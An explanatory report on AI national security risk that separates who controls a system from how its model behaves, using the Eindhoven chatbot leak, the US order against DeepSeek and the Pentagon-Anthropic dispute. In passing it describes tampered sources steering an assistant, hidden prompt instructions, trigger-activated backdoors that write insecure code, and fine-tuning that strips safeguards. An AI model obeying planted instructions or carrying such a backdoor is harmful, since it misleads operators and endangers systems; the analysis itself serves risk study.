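# Who controls an AI system and how it behaves: two kinds of national security risk

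## The two kinds of risk and how to tell them apart

Artificial intelligence can endanger a country's security in two ways. The first depends on who has power over an AI system, which includes any company or government that owns it, runs it, collects its data or controls its supply. A foreign supplier, for example, may read a ministry's files or cut off the ministry's service. The second depends on what the system does, whoever runs it. Even a model run by a loyal domestic company may help a terrorist or follow a stranger's hidden instructions.

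The distinction matters because the two risks need different remedies. A government that doesn't trust a supplier can exclude it and buy elsewhere. If the model behaves badly, switching to another supplier of the same model doesn't help, so the government has to test the model, demand retraining or restrict what it may do. The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose chatbots, which draft text, write computer code and answer questions, and AI agents, which use the same technology to carry out tasks with little supervision.

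### A document pasted into a chatbot

Suppose a civil servant pastes a confidential document into a foreign company's chatbot and asks for a summary. Something similar happened in the Dutch city of Eindhoven in autumn 2025, when officials uploaded personal data about residents and city employees to public AI websites, including the American service ChatGPT, according to NL Times' *Eindhoven officials expose resident data on public AI websites*. The city examined a 30-day sample and found CVs, internal reports and documents under the Jeugdwet, the Dutch law on youth care. Nobody knows the full extent of the breach, and NL Times later wrote that nobody could effectively delete the data.

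The national privacy regulator had warned a year earlier, in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *Caution* (2024), that the company behind a chatbot could gain unauthorized access to whatever staff type in. After the Eindhoven breach, the regulator said it had already counted dozens of such reports that year, according to NL Times' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns of rising AI chatbot data leaks*.

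The first kind of risk comes from who receives the text, and it exists even if the summary is flawless. The company's employees might read the text, or the company might train a later model on it. A government with legal power over the company might demand it, or a thief might steal it from the company's servers.

The model's answers are a separate source of risk. The summary might contain an invented fact or leave out the most important clause. The document might contain hidden text instructing the chatbot to mislead its reader, and the chatbot might comply. Moving the server into the ministry would prevent none of this. In Eindhoven, the known harm concerned only who received the information, not the quality of the chatbot's answers.

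### What there is to control

A chatbot has several parts, which different parties can control. The central part is the model, which consists of weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections in a network loosely inspired by the brain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, explains that training adjusts these connections when the model makes mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer may keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send queries and receive answers over the internet. It may instead publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Publication is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

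Control over training comes earlier and affects the model more deeply. The developer chooses the data and first trains the model on an enormous quantity of it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a further stage, the developer rewards the answers it wants and penalises the others. Bengio and colleagues point out that different developers sometimes carry out different stages, so a model's provenance (who made it, from what data and from which earlier model) can involve several developers.

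Somebody also has to host the model, which means running it on servers. The host can see what users send and what the model returns. It can also add other software around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain questions, to change what users see without changing the weights. The host holds users' data unless they have arranged otherwise, and users are sometimes wrong about who the host is. NL Times reported that a professor at Fontys University of Applied Sciences, also in Eindhoven, promoted a tool for use with student portfolios as a "local AI tool", although it ran on servers operated by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

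Updates and licences give a supplier continuing power after a model's release. Developers keep adjusting models, so the version a ministry tested in March may differ from the one it uses in June. On a hosted service, the provider decides when the model changes. An organisation that runs downloaded weights can keep the old version, but it depends on the developer for any improvement. The licence sets the legal terms of use. A supplier can enforce those terms on a hosted service by closing the user's account, but it cannot cut off access this way for users who run published weights themselves.

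This list is still short. In *SoK*, a review of AI in power grids, water systems and similar services, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) define the AI supply chain broadly enough to include the firms that label training data, the document collections a system searches, the chips and the cloud providers. They worry that many seemingly independent organisations depend on the same few components, so one compromised component could affect them all at once.

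### Definitions and a two-way test

A control-and-access risk depends on who owns, hosts or can command an AI system, who can access its data, or who can obtain the system or withhold it from others. A model risk comes from the model's own behaviour or weaknesses and would remain even if a trusted party owned and ran it.

We can tell the two kinds of risk apart by imagining two separate changes. The first gives the same model to a trusted owner and host. The second keeps the original owner and host but replaces the model with one that lacks the behaviour in question. The harm is a control-and-access risk if only the first change removes it, and a model risk if only the second does. Sometimes either change is enough, because the harm needed both conditions, and sometimes neither change helps.

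The Eindhoven leak is clearly a problem of who controls the system. Another model on the same servers would still have left the youth care files in the wrong hands, but the same model on a server the city was entitled to use would not have. An invented fact in a summary is just as clearly a problem of how the system behaves, because changing the model could prevent it and changing the server would not.

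An attack by a hostile outsider can be mainly a model risk rather than a control-and-access risk. Thapa and colleagues describe an imaginary electricity operator that uses an AI assistant to plan maintenance and handle incidents. An attacker tampers with a source that the assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. The attacker neither owns nor hosts the assistant, and a more trustworthy vendor running the same model would pass on the same bad advice, whereas a model better at recognising tampered material might not. On the test, this is therefore mainly a model risk, though the operator would also do well to secure its documents, which requires changing neither the vendor nor the model.

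Anyone applying the test must first decide who counts as trusted. The Dutch regulator objected that a company had no authority to see the data, and a Dutch company without authority would have been no better. A defence ministry may care much more about which government can give that company orders. The test shows what would follow from trusting or distrusting a given party, but it cannot settle that disagreement.

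### Four forms of control-and-access risk

*Exposure of data* is what happened in Eindhoven. The data at risk includes both the documents people upload and the questions they ask. A long record of a ministry's questions could reveal what it is planning. An agent with access to email or file stores increases the exposure because it may send the host things that no employee chose to share.

*Influence over outputs* means that whoever controls the system can steer what it tells its users. The host might add a standing instruction, filter out a topic or quietly substitute another version of the model. Changing the host removes this influence but not a slant that training has already put into the weights, which is one of the hard cases below.

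*Withdrawal of supply* means that a supplier closes accounts, raises prices sharply or stops issuing updates, whether by choice or on its government's orders. The supplier can benefit from the threat without carrying it out. Dependence on a supplier may also extend beyond the chatbot itself. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study of Chinese AI for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The study argues that as such models become the default on phones and other devices, their developers gain influence over chip design, because they can share technical information with hardware makers or withhold it.

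*Capability reaching an adversary* concerns the systems that other people use. A hostile state or group may download open weights, steal private ones, buy access under a false name or build its own model. It may also use distillation, training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have refined highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher, but it can spread advanced abilities quickly, even from models whose weights are private.

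Reducing one form of control-and-access risk can increase another. Open weights protect a user from losing access to a model, and a user that runs them on its own machines also keeps its data there. But releasing the weights also gives the capability to every adversary with the hardware to run the model. The owner of a closed service can monitor for abuse and cut off abusers, but the same control lets it monitor any customer and cut off their access. So a government that wants to reduce "control-and-access risk" has to say which form it means.

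### Where the test gives no clean answer

Misuse, the deliberate use of a model to do harm, is the most common case that is hard to classify. It belongs to both kinds of risk because it requires both a person with access to the model, as when a capability reaches an adversary, and a model that can help and does not refuse. For example, if a criminal group uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the harm could be prevented either by denying the group access or by giving it a model that cannot write such software or reliably refuses to.

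Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had the same problem when they sorted AI risks for a survey of experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They separated people using AI as a weapon from dangers in the capabilities themselves, but acknowledged that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

Open weights make the two kinds of risk harder to manage separately. A model's refusals come from training, and someone who holds the weights can train it further. Bengio and colleagues note that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove, and Remler writes that further training can strip even strong ones at minimal cost. Someone who wants to misuse such a model therefore needs it only to be able to help, rather than "able and willing". A developer that wants to prevent misuse must then leave the dangerous ability out of the model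 or withhold the weights, and withholding the weights is a decision about access.

Behaviour planted in training is also hard to classify, because the answer depends on *when* one imagines the change of owner. Suppose a developer trains a model to write subtly insecure code whenever a particular trigger appears, which is known as a backdoor. A ministry then downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers. Changing the owner at this point would leave the flaw in the weights, so the test gives "model risk". But if a trusted owner had been in charge before training, the flaw would never have existed, so the risk in the model's behaviour originally came from who controlled the system.

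Developers can plant behaviour in a model openly, and those who order it may not consider it sinister. As Remler describes, Chinese regulations from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and to refuse to generate content that "subverts state power". If a developer complies by training its model to do this, the behaviour the government required becomes part of the weights and is present in every copy. Rules about suppliers can keep such a model out, but once it has been adopted, only testing or retraining it can deal with that behaviour. Whether testing can find behaviour that a developer wants to hide is a separate question.

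### How other classifications divide the subject

Each of the four classifications of AI risk below comes close in places to separating control-and-access risk from model risk, but none draws exactly that line.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) started from the usual division at the time between misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways. They compared the two by what would have to change to prevent the harm, which is a malicious person's motives, incentives or access for misuse, and an engineer's patience, competence or caution for accidents. They then added a third category, structure, for situations in which changing any single actor would leave the risk about the same. If AI made it easier to track missiles and submarines, for example, nuclear states might fear for their ability to strike back and escalate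 early in a crisis, even though nobody had misused anything and no system had failed.

Accident is similar to model risk, and misuse falls partly under each kind of risk. In most cases of structural risk, neither change helps, although the category is loosely defined, and a later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treats it as overlapping with misuse and accident. A supplier that cuts off a customer doesn't clearly fit anywhere in the scheme, because it isn't using AI unethically and its system hasn't misbehaved.

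One of their examples also exposes a weakness in the two-way test. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The case involved neither a bad model nor a disloyal owner, because an owner whom a security service would trust may still be careless.

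Bengio and colleagues group risks under three headings. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Systemic risks are those that result from widespread deployment, and cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) Malfunctions are model risks almost by definition. Control-and-access risk barely appears, apart from the access half of misuse. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, covering only risks that arise at the frontier of capability and dropping privacy, so the Eindhoven leak would fall outside it. It discusses open weights at length, but mainly as a problem for managing risks, and access has no heading among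 the risks themselves.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts risks by cause. Its March 2026 version gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and records whether a human or an AI system causes each one, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The choice between human and AI does not separate controller from model, because a host that reads its customers' files and a criminal who writes malware with a chatbot both count as "human". Timing is more helpful, since a backdoor is classed as human, intentional and before deployment, which captures the feature that makes it hard to place with the two-way test.

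The database also shows why the distinction is useful. Slattery and colleagues observe that "privacy" can mean a model's tendency to leak sensitive material from its training data, or freedom from government surveillance. By the definitions above, leaking is a model risk, while surveillance by whoever runs the system is a control-and-access risk.

Remler comes closest in subject matter. He divides the national security risks of Chinese AI into two "vectors". State instrumentalization is the Chinese Communist Party's direct use of AI for its own ends, and proliferation and dependency covers the effects of Chinese systems spreading abroad. He applies each vector to three domains (physical force, belief and perception, economics and technology), which gives six categories. Three of these match the four forms of control-and-access risk fairly well. "Systemic presence" combines data access and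 intelligence collection with the spread of party-aligned ideas, "economic leverage" covers dependence and coercion, and "proxy empowerment" covers capabilities reaching hostile states and groups.

But Remler limits the framework to risks that arise from party rule. He largely leaves uncontrolled autonomous behaviour, which he says may not be unique to Chinese systems, to other research, and discusses it mainly where weak safeguards make the Chinese case worse. The proxy empowerment category also combines open-weight release, which is a matter of access, with weak guardrails, which are a matter of behaviour. Official lists can mix the two kinds of risk as well. By his account, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 counts both "supply chain safety" and "challenges to existing social order" as safety risks.

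| Classification | Closest to control-and-access risk | Closest to model risk | Both, or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | No category of its own | Accident | Misuse: both. Structure: mostly neither |
| Bengio and colleagues | No category of its own | Malfunctions | Malicious use: both. Systemic risks: mostly neither |
| Slattery and colleagues (by cause) | Some human-caused risks | Most AI-caused risks | Human misuse and planted behaviour: both |
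| Remler | State instrumentalization; most of proliferation and dependency | No category of its own | Proxy empowerment: both |

Different schemes divide the risks differently, so figures from one do not apply to another. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks they could classify to AI systems and 38% to humans, with the rest mixed or unclear. This gap does not show that model risk is greater, because the human share includes misuse, which needs a capable model. Slattery and colleagues also say that assigning a risk to one side simplifies cases in which people and systems interact. The percentages measure how often earlier writers listed a risk, not how likely or severe it is.

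## The case for putting the supplier and its government first

One way for a government to decide which risk to deal with first is to judge the supplier before the product. In the United States, advocates of this view apply it mainly to China, and in 2026 they got much of what they wanted. The government ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek off its civilian computer systems, and the chairmen of two House committees called for a ban on all Chinese models on those systems.

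### From legal power to dependence

The argument starts with a government's legal power to compel companies in its jurisdiction to hand over what they hold or change what they sell. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, made this point in spring 2026 when he began investigating two American firms that use Chinese models. He said Chinese AI companies "are beholden to Chinese law" and could give customers' data to the government if it asked, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*.

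A government's power to compel a chatbot's host matters because the host can read every prompt and alter every reply. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, raised both worries in a letter to the rental platform Airbnb. They warned that Chinese systems may "covertly censor and manipulate information", according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*.

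The customer might never find out about abuse, because copying a file leaves the original in place, a slightly slanted summary looks like any other, and a company under secret orders can't warn anyone. Advocates conclude that a government shouldn't wait for proof, which may come too late or not at all.

Meanwhile, the customer becomes more dependent on the tool as staff get used to it and programmers build other software on top of it. The House committee chairmen wrote to Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, about a "growing risk" that software across the American economy, government and defence industry would come to depend on Chinese models (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Remler adds that such dependence gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing does anything.

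Advocates want to judge the supplier first because the supplier of a hosted service can change the model after a ministry has tested it. A good test result therefore offers little reassurance if a hostile government can give the supplier orders. The argument is weaker for downloaded weights, because the developer no longer sees the prompts or controls the replies. Dependence on the developer is still a concern, as is anything the developer put into the model during training.

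### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

Officials who make this argument usually cite China's National Intelligence Law, adopted in June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help, and Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing them. The law also contains limits, at least on paper. The duty to cooperate applies "in accordance with law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

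Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, gave the US communications regulator an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm argued that Chinese law doesn't empower the government to force a manufacturer to plant backdoors in its equipment, and that the intelligence law doesn't reach Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the test was whether a Chinese company could refuse the security services in practice, not what the written law said. He saw no effective legal barrier to the services' demands.

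The dispute about foreign subsidiaries hardly affects DeepSeek's own chatbot, because the company stores users' data in China. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires organisations to cooperate when the security agencies collect data for national security purposes. So it's hard to deny that the Chinese government could lawfully obtain a user's prompts. It's much less clear whether it could lawfully order a developer to hide a flaw in a published model, since that depends on how broadly one interprets the word "assist".

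### What investigators have found about data transfers

South Korea has published some of the most detailed findings on DeepSeek. Its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers in February 2025 (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country the same month while the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, examined the app.

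The commission announced in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' personal information to three companies in China and one in the United States without obtaining consent or disclosing the transfers. DeepSeek had also sent users' prompts and information about their devices and networks to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it had used the cloud company to improve security and the user experience. The commission objected that this didn't require sending the prompts, and told DeepSeek to destroy those it had already transferred. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts on 10 April.

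These findings show that prompts went to China and that users didn't know who was receiving them. The transfers the commission described were between companies, so the findings don't show that the Chinese government received anything.

In February 2025, Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, found code on DeepSeek's login page that connected it to the infrastructure of China Mobile, a state-owned operator. This suggested a possible link to the state, but the researchers saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested the page in North America. Two months later, the House Select Committee on China went further and called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported.

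ByteDance's record gives better evidence that a supplier may misuse its access and that outsiders may struggle to notice. In December 2022 the company admitted that employees had obtained the TikTok data of American journalists while trying to find the source of leaks. In 2025 TikTok told Ireland's data regulator that it had stored some European users' data on servers in China. It had assured the regulator throughout a long inquiry that it hadn't, and the regulator had to rely on TikTok to correct this.

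### *TikTok v. Garland*

The US Supreme Court has considered whether the government may act on this kind of reasoning without proof of abuse. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The government argued that China could use TikTok to collect data on some 170 million American users, and could secretly make the app promote or bury particular content.

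In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025, the Court unanimously upheld the law on the basis of the concern about data alone. TikTok argued that the concern about manipulation was an objection to speech, which would have required the strictest constitutional review. The Court didn't settle that point. It assumed without deciding that the law raised a free speech question, and it applied a less demanding standard because the concern about data was unrelated to the content of the videos. It then concluded that Congress would have passed the law because of that concern alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the Court was right not to endorse the manipulation argument. The appeals court had accepted both justifications.

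TikTok also argued that China was unlikely to force it to hand over data. The Court answered that China had spent years gathering data on Americans, which made the US government's prediction reasonable even if China hadn't yet used TikTok to do so. The Court added that Congress didn't have to act against every company that collects similar data. But it stressed that its ruling was narrow and rested on TikTok's scale, the sensitivity of its data and its exposure to foreign control.

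The decision would help a government defend restrictions on a chatbot hosted in China. It would help much less in defending a ban on public use of a downloaded model over its slanted answers. A model on an American server need not send any data to China, and the Court did not rule on whether fear of manipulation would have been enough on its own. The government has a separate statute for restricting what federal agencies buy.

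### The order against DeepSeek

That statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which draws its members from several agencies and reviews risks from technology suppliers. On the council's recommendation, the Secretary of Homeland Security can bar civilian agencies from buying from a supplier and order them to remove its products. Secretary Markwayne Mullin took both steps against DeepSeek in Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01.

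The government published the order in the Federal Register on 20 October 2026, months after it took effect. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. But the order, reproduced in an appendix to the notice, has an original release date of 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The law firm Wiley also says the order was issued on 24 July, in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), so this report uses that date.

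Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must remove their products immediately unless they obtain an exception. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which can include software from an American vendor. The duty extends to many contractors. Wiley advises that those with the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry, including into their subcontractors' products, and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of identifying it. The order does not apply to private use.

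The civilian order also leaves out national security systems, but the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders against DeepSeek, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The law firm notes that neither gives reasons, and that the civilian order is broader because it covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's technology.

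An agency can ask for an exemption, a partial waiver or more time. It must identify the product, give a reason for the exception, such as a critical task or the national interest, and describe how it would reduce the risk. The decision belongs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the department. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) puts the deadline at 60 days after the order was issued, whereas CyberScoop describes it as 60 days' advance notice. If ExecutiveGov is right, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. Mullin must review the order within a year and annually after that.

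Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". The table sorts his department's reasons by kind of risk. The reasons come from CyberScoop's account; IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), which describes the malware warning; and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, which describes the warning about harmful content.

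| Reason the department gave | Kind of risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government wide access to company data | Control-and-access | A trusted host elsewhere would remove it |
| DeepSeek collects personal information when users open accounts and may track their devices | Control-and-access | An agency running the model itself needs no DeepSeek account |
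| Prompts from officials or contractors could reach the Chinese government and yield "actionable intelligence" | Control-and-access | The harm depends on who receives the prompts |
| DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical security flaws | Neither, strictly | The flaws are in the app, so a different model wouldn't fix them |
| The models may contain malware or other security weaknesses | Model, though the supplier may have planted it | Anything in the model files would survive a change of host |
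| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Model | The same model could do so on any server |

The reasons concerning data are the best supported, since DeepSeek's servers are in China and the South Korean commission had already documented the transfer of prompts. The evidence about malware is weaker. According to IBTimes UK, the department supported that warning with research on the iPhone app, but that research doesn't show that the model files contain anything malicious. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* attributes the research to the security firm NowSecure, which had reported in February 2025 that the app sent some data without encryption. That would expose the data to anyone able to watch the network, including people with no connection to China.

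The concerns about data also don't justify the whole order. If an American vendor runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers, the prompts need not go to China, yet the rule on third-party products appears to cover that vendor too. For such a product, the department's case depends on its concerns about the model or on a general distrust of the developer. Not all governments set the same limits.

The order probably removed few copies of the chatbot itself. The Pentagon's network agency had begun blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reported in 2025 that the Department of Agriculture had recorded one attempt to reach the service since January. The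 order's main effect is therefore likely to be on contractors and on software that contains DeepSeek under another name.

### The House chairmen's report

*Beijing's AI Playbook*, the report that Garbarino and Moolenaar published on 20 November 2026, also starts from hidden use. They opened their investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and added the food delivery company DoorDash in July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). All three companies supplied documents and briefed the staff. The investigators also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics, according to the committee's report, which has a classified annex.

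The chairmen say Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy but are hard to track because downloading one requires no contract with its developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), they put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models at 41%. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

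The chairmen next find that companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that American developers offer no competitive alternative. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's figure that an American model can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text through an API. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the chairmen used, behind six Chinese ones. They also find that much of China's progress comes from copying American models through distillation, and that American firms sell training data to Chinese laboratories.

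Their fourth finding is that China is deliberately building dependence. They cite a State Council instruction to create an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen say Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The last finding is largely about the model, while most of the others concern access and dependence. The chairmen say the risks are growing as the models improve, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave. Their examples include research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks by itself.

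The investigation weakened one of the chairmen's original claims. In April Moolenaar had warned that Chinese companies could hand over data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere. But Airbnb told the investigators that it runs Qwen on American servers, and both Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the chairmen conceded that American hosting makes customers' data much less likely to go straight to China. Their case against Chinese companies' models therefore rests much more on future dependence and on what training may have put into the models.

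The chairmen cite two earlier cases of dependence on Chinese technology. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned about equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms firm, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The Chinese company DJI then filled the American market with cheap drones, and police forces, farmers and power companies came to rely on them before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. The chairmen think AI could be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and distribute it inside other products without disclosing its origin.

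They are right about tracing, as Composer 2 shows, but replacement looks easier than they suggest. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model doesn't require physical work on masts, and a company that has downloaded the weights can keep using them while it looks for another model. Cursor has told the committees that it is considering moving away from Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*.

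The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that they would bar recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on such models. To expose hidden use, the chairmen propose a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically, punish illicit distillation, share more threat information and work with allies. To support an American alternative, they would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, lawful access to leading American models for training, and federal customers.

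Uren praises the plan for an American alternative but calls the account of specific security risks "a bit handwavy". He argues that if ordinary tests can't find the danger in Chinese models, they probably can't find it in any AI system, wherever it comes from. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, is more sympathetic to the chairmen. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), he says companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to get a lower initial cost. DoorDash, at least, says it treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which is what Uren would advise for any model.

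### Objections and replies

Critics of the supplier-first argument point out that American services collect much the same data. CyberScoop noted of the order against DeepSeek that some of Mullin's privacy concerns could also apply to American models. The US government can also compel American companies to provide data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it require American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms that a valid warrant covers data that an American provider stores overseas. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent.

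One reply is that a US agency's concern is whether a rival state can obtain its data, however much the company collects. Access by the US government doesn't raise that concern. A second reply is that American companies can fight an order in court, as Microsoft did up to the Supreme Court over a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Chinese companies have no comparable protection against their country's security services. This difference is real, but American surveillance orders can also be secret, and a company's right to object doesn't give a foreign ministry any control over the result.

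These replies are persuasive in Washington but less so in Paris or Delhi. A French ministry may still trust the United States more than China, because of France's alliance with the United States and the American courts, but it is judging two foreign governments. If the supplier-first argument is sound, every country has a reason to be wary of any supplier that another state can command. Singling out China requires further evidence about Chinese intentions and conduct.

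A harder objection is that the Chinese government may have the power to demand data without having used it. According to FedScoop, a US official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was assisting Chinese military and intelligence operations, but the public evidence doesn't show the government collecting DeepSeek users' prompts. The House investigators found that a military tender in July 2026 required DeepSeek's model for a cyber training facility. The tender shows that the Chinese military wants to use the model, which anyone can download, but it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek does with its customers' data.

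Advocates answer that secret demands on a supplier leave little public evidence, and that a government can't get its secrets back once they have leaked. They add that a ministry with other chatbots available loses little by refusing this one. These are good reasons for caution with confidential documents, but weaker reasons for keeping Chinese models out of an American company's customer service, where the data may be less sensitive, the model may run on American servers and the alternative may cost many times more. The possibility of secret demands also can't settle the matter by itself, because anyone could raise the same suspicion about any foreign supplier, and no amount of good behaviour would count against it.

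China's government rejects the suspicion. When South Korea and other countries restricted DeepSeek in February 2025, China's foreign ministry accused them of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. It added that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. But a request under the National Intelligence Law would be legal in China, so this denial doesn't rule out the kind of demand critics fear.

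## The case for putting access to the models first

A country that trusts all its suppliers may still be in danger because of who has the best AI models. An enemy may obtain a model that helps it break into computer networks, or the country may lose a model that its own defenders rely on. Both can happen at once, for example if a hostile group downloads a capable model for free while a foreign government's order cuts a ministry off from a better one.

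Only a few companies make the most capable models, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Every other country therefore depends on what those companies and their two governments decide. Even the US government may face a supplier that won't sell on its terms, as it did with the American company Anthropic in early 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of general-purpose models. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used a special version, Claude Gov, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of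 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

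Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By an account the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

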